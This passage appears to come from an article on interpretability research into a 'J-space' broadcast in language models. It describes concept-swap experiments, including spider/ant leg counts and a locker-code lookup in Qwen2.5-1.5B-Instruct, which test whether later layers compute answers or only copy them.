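The second and third designs differ only in their training data. Both need the broadcast, but the receiving module does the reasoning in one and only repeats the result in the other. The fourth design shows the opposite risk. The model uses the broadcast when it is there, but removing it has little effect because the second route can replace it.

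By this standard, the evidence for the J-space is stronger than a wiring diagram could provide. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6, so later layers seem to combine the new concept with the question. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of the answer. That suggests the model works out the answer after it represents the concept, rather than the "ant" vector already containing "6".

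He and Wu also ran their test on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to name a person and then look up that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They suggest testing workspace-like representations in large models next. For the J-space, such a test would mean moving a concept between two texts that attach different facts to it, so that a copied answer would differ from a newly computed one.
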